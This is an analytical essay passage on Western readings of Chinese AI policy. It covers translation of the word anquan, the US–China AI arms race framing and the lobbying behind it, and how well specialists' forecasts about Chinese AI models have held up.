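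Zhang and colleagues also describe the generative AI measures as establishing government oversight of AI development, which overstates their scope. The measures apply only once the public has access to a model, so a company can train one of any size and use it internally without falling under them. That limit is sensible for rules about chatbot output, but it leaves out the stage that matters most to someone who fears that an AI system could escape human control inside a laboratory.

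People who worry about such risks have disagreed over how seriously to take Chinese documents. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, dismisses a Chinese AI guideline as a "PR statement", in response to hopes that it showed Beijing was willing to join an AI disarmament treaty. That may be fair for a diplomatic declaration, but it would be wrong for the measures, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls "a binding national regulation, not a law". A better test comes from another post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, which argues that Chinese appeals for cooperation on safety will not persuade American leaders while China's leading AI companies have worse safety practices than Elon Musk's xAI, but that a binding rule as strong as California's would be a serious signal.

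The claim that China leads on AI safety is still wrong, but slightly less so than in 2023. A national standards committee, TC260, published an AI safety framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework covers loss of human control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but it is non-binding. A technical standard for testing generative AI before release followed in April 2025. It is recommended, not compulsory, and its 31 categories of risk concern content, discrimination, fair competition, individual rights and reliability. In October 2025 Beijing amended the Cybersecurity Law, which is binding, to mention the monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

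The later rules have also returned to the concern that users may become too dependent on generated content. The April 2023 draft told providers to prevent this for all users, but the final measures mention only minors. Chatbots that act as friends or lovers have since made the issue harder to ignore. By October 2026, Nik Roeingh was comparing how China and Europe regulate such companions in a post listed under European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Regulation of AI*. Both versions of the 2023 rules covered labels for AI-generated images and video by referring companies to the earlier regulation on deepfakes.

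### Safety, security or both

Some of the confusion about what China regulates comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, while security means protection from enemies, criminals or unrest. A translator who picks the wrong word can make a censorship rule look like one about dangerous machines.

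| Chinese phrase | Where it appears | Best English | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 网络安全法 | Draft, Art. 1 | Security ("Cybersecurity Law") | Concerns attacks, data and control of online information |
| 安全评估 | Draft, Art. 6 | Security ("security assessment") | Concerns services that can sway opinion or mobilize people |
| 安全可信的软件 | Draft, Art. 3 | Security ("secure and reliable software") | Concerns software that China can trust |
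| 安全、稳健、持续的服务 | Draft, Art. 14 | Either | Concerns a service that works dependably |
| 人工智能安全治理框架 | TC260 framework | Both | Covers cyberattacks as well as loss of human control |

The assessment in the second row is the most likely to mislead. The assessment in the 2023 rules comes from an earlier regulation on online services with "public opinion properties", so "security assessment" describes its purpose much better than "safety assessment". An English reader who sees "safety" will probably imagine engineers checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

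The word has been translated differently in the clause on software. DigiChina's translators wrote "secure and reliable", while China Law Translate wrote "safe and reliable" in the parallel clause of the final measures. A reader who compared the two might think the drafters had shifted their attention from espionage to accidents. Mei Danowski, a security analyst, used both expressions in a single contribution to DigiChina's 2026 forum when discussing a similar phrase in the five-year plan. Danowski explained that the aim there was to depend less on foreign products, which, of the two words, only "secure" conveys.

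Translators sometimes need both "safety" and "security" to convey *anquan*. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, describe the measures' main concern as "information content safety and security", probably translating a single *anquan*. The phrase is clumsy but accurate, because the rules cover both fraud that harms individuals and speech that the Party considers a threat. In its English texts, the Chinese foreign ministry called for international work on AI "development, security, and governance" in October 2023 and for a "safety governance framework" in July 2025. The change probably reflects the translators' choices, or what foreign audiences wanted to hear, more than any change in policy.

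The choice mattered most in the reception of the third plenum, a Party meeting in July 2024. The Economist reported that the meeting's official document had for the first time called for monitoring AI safety, "a reference to the technology's potential to endanger humans", and read this as Xi Jinping's clearest signal yet that he took the fears of AI doomers seriously. In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, quoted this passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*.

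The Economist had some reason for its reading, since the document listed AI alongside natural disasters and biological hazards. But *anquan* can refer to leaked data, cyberattacks or political rumors just as well as to AI endangering humanity. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 has a similar list, which puts AI *anquan* next to earthquakes and infectious diseases but also next to network data security. Zhang and colleagues, who translate the phrase as "artificial intelligence security", still take the list as a sign that officials are thinking about catastrophes. Either translation is defensible, but the English word "safety" is not evidence of what the Chinese officials had in mind.

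The same MIRI memo contains better evidence. Zhang Jun told the Security Council that countries must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and the meaning of that statement does not depend on how *anquan* is translated. TC260's framework also explicitly names loss of control. Other items in the memo are weaker evidence. Several quote individual scientists, and one cites DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan to claim that China has shown willingness to cooperate since 2017. Other writers quote the same text as proof of a bid for dominance.

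### Counting expansions and restrictions

One could count how often policy loosens or tightens across thousands of documents instead of arguing over single ones. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, November 2026) seems to offer such a count. Among pairs of AI-policy directives from Xi Jinping's time in office, it found 1,147 "expansions" and 86 "restrictions". These numbers do not mean that Beijing has been freeing AI companies from regulation at a ratio of 13 to 1, though someone who saw only the numbers could conclude that.

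The researchers paired earlier and later paragraphs from Chinese policy documents. Experts labeled 1,000 pairs, on many subjects besides AI, by whether the later paragraph continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the policy in the earlier one, or dealt with something else. The researchers then trained a language model on these labels and applied it to about 66,000 pairs on AI from 1980 to 2024.

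In the study, an "expansion" is a policy that covers more, spends more, or imposes more or stricter obligations, and a "restriction" is one that covers less or relaxes its obligations. One example of expansion is a 2004 notice that set staffing standards for village water stations, which gave the stations more rules to follow. By these definitions, a new censorship duty for chatbots and a new subsidy would both be expansions. The softening of the generative AI rules between April and July 2023 would mostly be a restriction, even though it gave companies more freedom.

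Chang and colleagues seem to overlook this when they write that their results show China's AI policy is "not the monotonic tightening often portrayed in Western media". If Beijing had only tightened its rules every year, their method would still have produced many expansions and almost no restrictions, which is close to what they found. The result is consistent with growing support for AI, growing control over it, or both. It does show that Chinese officials have added to earlier AI policies much more often than they have cut them back.

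The exact figures are also shaky. The model judged 93.3 percent of the 65,311 pairs from the Xi era to be about different policies, so it labeled only a small share as expansions. Mislabeling just 1 percent of the unrelated pairs as expansions would have added about 600 false ones. Even experts found the distinctions hard. Two of them independently labeled a sample, and of the 20 pairs that both marked as a continuation, an expansion or a restriction, they gave the same label to only 7, about as many as they would have by guessing.

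The pairs also represent Chinese AI policy unevenly. About 94 percent involve provincial documents, and a quarter come from Jilin province alone. The imbalance between expansions and restrictions also appears in the smaller set of central government pairs, where the model classified 7.6 percent of cases under Xi as expansions and 0.1 percent as restrictions. Chang and colleagues note that all 18 outright reversals date from the Xi era. This is unsurprising, because the study has fewer than 750 earlier pairs, which would contain less than one reversal at the same rate. The data end in 2024, before the AI+ opinions and the amended Cybersecurity Law.

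## Did misreadings produce the arms race framing?

Whether misreadings produced the arms race framing depends partly on which version of it is meant. In the ordinary version, the United States and China compete for the lead in AI much as they compete in batteries. In the strong version, they are racing to AGI, and whoever gets there first will permanently dominate the other. A Chinese document can easily support the first version without supporting the second.

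### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged lawmakers in the top recommendation of its annual report to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the report, proposes that the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and that the Pentagon give what they need a priority rating normally kept for major defense programs.

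The commissioners' account of the 2017 plan is surprisingly mild. They describe it as a call for more funding and support to make China "a leader" in AI by 2030, which is closer to the Chinese than DigiChina's "primary". They also mention the AI+ initiative and Google's AlphaGo defeating China's top Go player in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". They concede that the United States leads in most of the building blocks of AI and that China is having "mixed success".

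Their more alarming claims are about technology in general. Under the heading "China Has Long Sought Dominance in Emerging Technologies", they write that China hopes to "eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power". They write this just after discussing Xi Jinping's slogan "new quality productive forces", which is about new sources of economic growth and does not by itself support so large a claim.

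The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was trying to build AGI. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. Yet one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

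Lovely also found technical errors. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". They defined AGI both as AI that is "as good as" people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear what their program would have to achieve. These errors cast doubt on the commission's grasp of AI but have little bearing on what China wants.

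Lovely's own evidence about China is weaker. Lovely compared the 2017 plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry with market forecasts and concluded that Beijing wanted normal industrial growth. But a target set in 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT, and a sales figure is weak evidence of research goals. Lovely did not claim to have proved that China wasn't racing. The narrower finding, that the commission had published no evidence for Helberg's claim, is sound.

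The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in a comment, which Obsolete republished, with the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. He reported that the Chinese expected to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then make more money from it, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without clear orders from the top. This is one visitor's account, and it predates the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025.

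Gwern's main objection does not depend on whether Hsu was right. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern complains that advocates of racing never say which option they mean or why a government would go through with it. The Manhattan Project is a warning, because its leaders carried on after it was obvious that Germany, the original reason for the project, had no serious program.

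Two commissioners defended the proposal in a February 2025 interview with Axios, but neither cited a Chinese document. Michael Kuiken, who had first suggested the proposal, said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. Randall Schriver was more worried about being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead" than about too little regulation.

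Even a perfect translation of every Chinese policy would not change Kuiken's argument. Kuiken starts from what China might be able to do and advises against relying on information that suggests otherwise. Helberg's claim was about what China was already doing, so evidence could refute it. But Helberg didn't name a Chinese text that could have been misread, so a translator could do little to correct the claim.

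*The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, found that the proposal had not significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which is the ordinary version of the arms race framing.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a Chinese state push for AGI, made the fullest argument against the strong version in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes its main passages. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, but almost everyone promoting the strong version was in the West, and many of them stood to gain from it through investment, lighter regulation or political influence.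 He thought that a race to AGI did exist, but mostly between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke added evidence from the Chinese side in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were a promising step toward it but probably not enough. There was also no sign of a huge state investment in AGI. The article accepts that some rivalry over AI is inevitable.

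The claim that the strong story comes mainly from the West is the best supported part of this argument. Chinese executives talk about AGI, but it is American executives and officials who say their country must reach it first. The claim about motives explains less, because a company can profit from a true story. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks it plausible that a lead in AI could at some point become permanent. If so, even people with no financial stake would have reason to fear coming second.

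### What companies gained from the story

AI companies have told officials about a race with China since at least 2017. That year, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned officials from American intelligence agencies that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said his company would need billions in public money to keep pace. One official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". China's 2017 AI plan could not have justified the claim, because the plan mentions general AI only in a list of research topics.

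Other companies used China to argue against regulation or for military contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim is hard to reconcile with CSET's estimate that the two governments' research spending was roughly equal, or with the large American lead in private investment. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer does not show how much of that increase lobbying caused.

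In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

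In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The date presumably comes from the 2017 plan, but the plan does not mention overtaking the United States. Like Schmidt's paraphrase, the warning presents a goal for China as a threat to America. OpenAI went on to ask for relief from state AI laws and from copyright restrictions on training data. The misreading was useful because it gave OpenAI a deadline it could attribute to Beijing, but OpenAI would have wanted lighter regulation even if its staff had read the plan correctly.

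This reporting shows that companies used the race story, but not that they created it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces industry's use of the idea against regulation back to the mid-2010s, possibly before the 2017 plan. Companies have also used it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China to call for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Neither argument would work on officials who weren't already worried about China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

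The Transformer article does not independently support Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with him and two others. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder has paid for work at CSET and the research organization RAND, two of the groups that, according to the article, seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

### The case that the rivalry is real

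Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest too. In DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Martin Chorzempa quotes the plan's aim of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in its 2021 predecessor. The increase is good evidence that AI has moved from the edge of Chinese planning to the center, although ChatGPT came out between the two plans, and a policy of putting AI into every industry is bound to mention it often.

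Chorzempa also finds military metaphors, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions". This probably translates 攻坚 (*gongjian*), an idiom for tackling hard problems that officials also use about reducing poverty, so it sounds more warlike in English than it should. Translation doesn't explain the phrase "fierce international competition", however. Chorzempa sees "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, although the American plan is blunter in seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

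Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects more Chinese examples. In April 2025 Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips. That February, the computer scientist Gao Wen had described AI in People's Daily as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony".

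Abiri concludes that Party leaders treat AI as "a zero-sum contest for national survival". The quotations do not fully support this, because Gao is a scientist and Zhang was accusing another country of seeking dominance. PauseAI also seems to have used Zhang's speech, as evidence that China is open to a pause. Abiri admits that evidence about Beijing's motives is more circumstantial than evidence about Washington's, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

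American officials would have had reason to worry even if none of these texts existed. Abiri cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the model as proof that the race was "very competitive". Before a summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026, Marina Zhang (2026) expected the most important bargaining to be over chips, models, supply chains and technical standards. Two governments can fight over all of these without misreading each other's plans. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and another between the superpowers.

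Suspicion alone can also drive a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of an intense security dilemma, in which each country builds up its strength because it can't be sure what the other intends, which alarms the other into doing the same. Lovely compares the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. New intelligence eventually showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans dozens. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count. Each side could fear a gap for years without being able to check whether it exists.

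The strong version also rests on a theory that Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". According to this theory, if AI systems become able to do most AI research, the country with the best systems can improve them faster than anyone else, so even a small lead keeps growing. That country uses its lead to develop weapons its rivals can't counter, and eventually it can shut down their AI programs by force or threat. The doctrine assumes that the leading country stays in control of its own AI, which many researchers doubt.

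None of this reasoning comes from a Chinese document. Someone who accepts it may want to race even if there is only a small chance that China is racing, because losing would be permanent. According to the forum post *China won't win the AI race*, people who expect AI to bring gradual economic and military advantages rather than a permanent victory may see even more reason to race.

The theory has influenced policy. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it needs. That idea, too, is about how AI works and does not depend on any translation of the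 2017 plan.

Chinese intentions matter at one point in the argument. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing usually say that China would race whatever the United States did. If that is wrong, American restraint might lead to Chinese restraint, and racing could be a mistake even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument. An accurate account of Chinese policy could therefore change minds, although published plans can't show how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown that has never happened.

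### Comparing the causes

| Cause | What it adds to the framing | Would the framing survive a perfect translation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A hint, in words like "primary", that only one country can lead | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Selective reading and strengthened paraphrase | A 2030 deadline, and the claim that Beijing has announced a bid for dominance | Yes, with less to quote |
| Commercial interest | Money, advertising and constant repetition | Yes, because companies could point to Chinese products |
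| Strategic theory | The belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good | Yes, though better evidence might weaken the claim that China would race anyway |
| Chinese progress | A rival that is close behind | Yes |

Timing also suggests that misreadings were not the main cause. A full English translation of the 2017 plan came out that summer, and translators have since covered many later documents. If misreadings had been driving the framing, it should have weakened as translations accumulated. Instead it grew stronger, especially after ChatGPT and DeepSeek changed people's views of what AI and China could do. This evidence is imperfect because many politicians probably have not read the translations.

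The most important American measure was the Biden administration's broad controls on chip exports to China, imposed in October 2022. Several of the officials who did the key work had been at CSET, according to a WIRED report that Transformer cites. CSET is one of the main publishers of Chinese AI policy in English, so it is hard to argue that these officials supported the controls because they lacked good translations.

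The same kind of mistake can also lead people to opposite conclusions. Amadori and colleagues write that the Chinese government has announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics. Their source is an announcement by the Bank of China, which is a commercial bank, though state-owned. They use the figure to argue for urgent international limits on AI, because they fear that a race could end in human extinction, but someone in Washington could use it to argue for racing.

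Misreadings probably mattered most in 2017 and 2018, when there were few Chinese AI products to judge and China's AI plan was the best-known evidence of its ambitions. CSIS and the defense contractor Booz Allen compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic from that period. But Americans who read an accurate summary of the plan would still have learned that China wanted to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and to use AI in its armed forces, and many would have been alarmed by that alone.

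The ordinary version of the framing therefore doesn't depend on misreadings, because China is a capable rival and its leaders say they are competing. The strong version depends on the theory that AGI brings permanent victory, which companies with a stake in it helped to spread. Misreadings made both versions easier to promote. Without them, the public debate would probably have been somewhat calmer, with fewer claims that Beijing had set a date for defeating the United States.

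### Can the story make itself true?

The arms race framing could start a race even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing but think it may feel compelled to if the framing becomes widely accepted. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American efforts to hold back Chinese AI lead China to look for ways to pressure the United States, possibly including over Taiwan.

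The 15th Five-Year Plan shows some signs of this. Triolo, writing for DigiChina, calls it "sharper" and "more security-driven" than the previous plan, which predated the broad chip controls. American writers can now quote its language as evidence that China was racing all along. But Beijing was already thinking competitively five years before those controls, when its 2017 AI plan called for seizing the strategic initiative in the field. Much of China's response to the controls has gone into making its own chips and getting more out of its data centers. Both would help in a race to AGI, but a country cut off from foreign chips would need them anyway.

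The arms race story may also weaken people in China who want stricter safety rules. Sacks, the New America fellow, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also quotes the plan's claim that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. A Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the race story is also used against safety rules in the United States, where companies cite China whenever legislators propose them.

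American policy has not consistently followed the arms race framing. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the Action Plan's tagline, "Winning the Race", with the administration's decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Washington later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States is not fully committed to racing either. A government that expected chips to decide a permanent victory would be very unlikely to sell them to its main rival. Some of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon, and David Sacks has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

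By September 2026 the dispute was about whether the United States could slow AI development without losing its lead over China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, but only as far as American companies could slow down and stay ahead of China. On 13 September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. He said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that whoever wins the race "wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat". The next day China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen (2026) reported all of these remarks in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

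Neither Trump nor Johnson mentions a Chinese plan in the remarks that Chen reports. Trump's reason for continuing is that America is ahead, and that reason would apply whether Beijing wanted AGI or only better factory robots. Guo's statement is not a reliable guide to Chinese policy either, because Beijing would benefit if Washington lifted its restrictions, and only six months earlier it had adopted a plan that describes international competition as fierce. Quoting either the statement or the plan alone would be selective.

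## How often the specialists themselves were right

Specialists can improve the public debate about Chinese AI only if they are right more often than the people they correct. They have usually been more accurate about the wording of documents, although DigiChina's translators made mistakes too. Specialists also tell the public how good Chinese AI is and how fast it will improve, and some of those claims are now old enough to check. The claims that can be checked come from a handful of well-known articles, and Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote or contributed to most of them, so they aren't enough to judge how accurate the whole field has been.

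### Where Chinese models stand

In late 2026, American companies still make the best models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies developed every model at the frontier of that index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

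Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged by only four months on average since January. Many of these models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

The gap between Chinese and American models varies by month and by test. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at front-end coding, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, estimated that it cost about half as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), went well beyond those results. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

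Two quiet months followed, and the columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) described growing doubts about whether Chinese models were finished, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that it came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But by Moonshot's own figures, it scored 30 points below Astra on a test of scientific computing. Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. American companies soon released stronger models, however, and by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the best of them by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

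Some published figures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These figures measure the gap in performance, while Epoch and CAISI measure it in time, so a Chinese company can be 3 percent behind and still need half a year to catch up.

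### The claims and what happened

The earliest claims come from Triolo and Goodrich, who assessed China's prospects in February 2018, seven months after the 2017 plan. Ding gave his view in July 2019 in an interview with Vanian (2019), *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, and spoke to the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. That same month, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Americans should not let fear of China stop them from regulating AI. The latest claims come from Ding (2024), *China's AI Implementation Gap*.

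| Date | Who | Claim | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2018 | Triolo and Goodrich | Companies, not the government, will drive China's advances in core AI | Right |
| Feb. 2018 | Triolo and Goodrich | The foreign lead in AI chips is "insurmountable" | The lead has lasted, but the claim has no date |
| July 2019 | Ding | People exaggerate China's strength in AI | Fair at the time, but not a forecast |
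| June 2023 | Ding | Regulators will probably soften the April draft | Right, within weeks |
| June 2023 | Ding | Companies may build business tools instead of public chatbots | Wrong |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Chinese language models trail by "years, not months" | Too pessimistic |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | China does not look ready to surge ahead | Right so far |
| Nov. 2024 | Ding | China is worse at adopting AI than at inventing it | Unsettled |

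Triolo and Goodrich have the best record. China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, although researchers from Tsinghua, a state university, founded Z.ai. On chips, they found that the only Chinese maker of graphics processors funded by the national chip fund was at least ten years behind, and that no Chinese company was among the ten biggest spenders on chip research, which together spent $35.9 billion in 2017. Eight years later, Chinese AI companies were still short of computing power. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the forecast came true partly for a reason Triolo and Goodrich had not given.

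In 2019 Ding was mainly answering people who thought China was already close to leading. He said China had more AI papers and patents, but researchers outside China cited American ones more often. He also said China's database of over a billion faces was not unique, because the FBI had access to more than 640 million. These were good answers at the time, but the point about papers is weaker now. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, China accounts for 41 percent of top papers.

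The specialists were most clearly wrong when they said Chinese models were "years, not months" behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese researchers thought their models were at least two or three years behind. In the Asterisk interview, Ding put the gap at one and a half to two years, which is how long Chinese labs had taken to match GPT-3. But the largest gap Epoch has measured since 2023 is 14 months.

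Part of the difference may come from how people measure China's lag. In June 2023 a researcher could truthfully say that the best Chinese models only matched American models from two years before. But Chinese labs were speeding up, so they would not necessarily need two more years to reach the American level of June 2023. The essay did allow that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", but a reader who remembered only its main argument would have been badly prepared for DeepSeek's January 2025 release, which American Affairs counts as a surprise to America.

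Toner, Xiao and Ding's broader conclusion has held up better, since no Chinese model has taken the overall lead. Their argument that the United States could regulate AI without losing to China remains untested, because Washington has not adopted the kind of regulation they wanted. They also compared Chinese developers to a slow cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. That claim is also untested, although it matters a great deal now that some American executives are calling for slower development.

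Ding's 2024 essay is hard to score on adoption. Much of its evidence predates ChatGPT. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate, and in 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun projects to improve their business with data. Ding also cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that China is short 5 million AI workers. However, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) judges that China leads in physical AI, such as robots. A country can lead in robots and still have many companies that barely use AI, so a fair test would need recent adoption rates for both countries.

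People who expected China to progress faster have done no better. Ding's essay describes a 2020 report by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt that stressed China's growing strength, and a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that suggested China was about to overtake the United States in developing new AI. China had not done so by late 2026. Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China might catch up in about five years was also too early. None of these forecasts came mainly from specialists in Chinese policy.

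The analyst John Lee is a better example of a confident specialist. In *Overtaking on the Curve*, a 2023 study of military AI, Lee described China's "internal means for AI development" as robust enough that military analysts had to pay attention. That assessment was closer to what followed than "years, not months", though it is too vague to score.

The specialists' worst error here was to underestimate China's abilities. They had spent years correcting people who exaggerated those abilities, which may have made them slow to notice when the exaggerations came closer to the truth. This is only a guess, because it rests on a few specialist claims, most of them from one person.

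### Reading a text and forecasting a country

Interpreting a document takes different knowledge than forecasting a country's progress. Anyone who reads Chinese can check an interpretation against the text the same day. A forecast about AI models depends on chips, engineers, money and what foreign rivals do, and policy documents contain little information about these.

Knowing the bureaucracy helps predict what officials will do. Ding's forecast about the generative AI draft came from knowing how regulators had treated earlier drafts. Few people could have made that forecast from an English translation of the draft alone.

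But in the same interview, Ding underestimated how much companies would put up with to reach the public. He correctly expected regulators to stay concerned about services that can sway the public, but he suggested that companies might avoid the regulatory burden by selling AI to businesses instead of offering public chatbots. Within three weeks of the final measures taking effect, companies were reportedly getting approval for public services.

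By contrast, Triolo and Goodrich made good forecasts but paraphrased the 2017 plan badly. In their table of Chinese policies, they call it a "roadmap for China to dominate AI sector globally by 2030". They used the same unsupported word as Schmidt, "dominate", even though Triolo had helped translate the plan.

Ding has also treated draft rules as if they were in force. In November 2024 he wrote that the April 2023 draft rules "require" developers to verify their training data, and called this a serious obstacle to releasing models to the public. The milder final measures had taken effect more than a year earlier. He acknowledged in the next sentence that Beijing had relaxed some provisions, but left the outdated example in place.

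Specialists in Chinese policy can also be wrong about American policy. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast with Ding, *The AI Race*, carries a correction. Ding had said that the October 2022 chip controls applied only to military users, but they also required a license for sales to any user in China.

### What studies of forecasters have found

Researchers have found similar limits in other fields. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on more than 80,000 forecasts he had collected over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For a typical question, they gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

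On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances. They did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. Specialists in a region forecast its future no better than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas and admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

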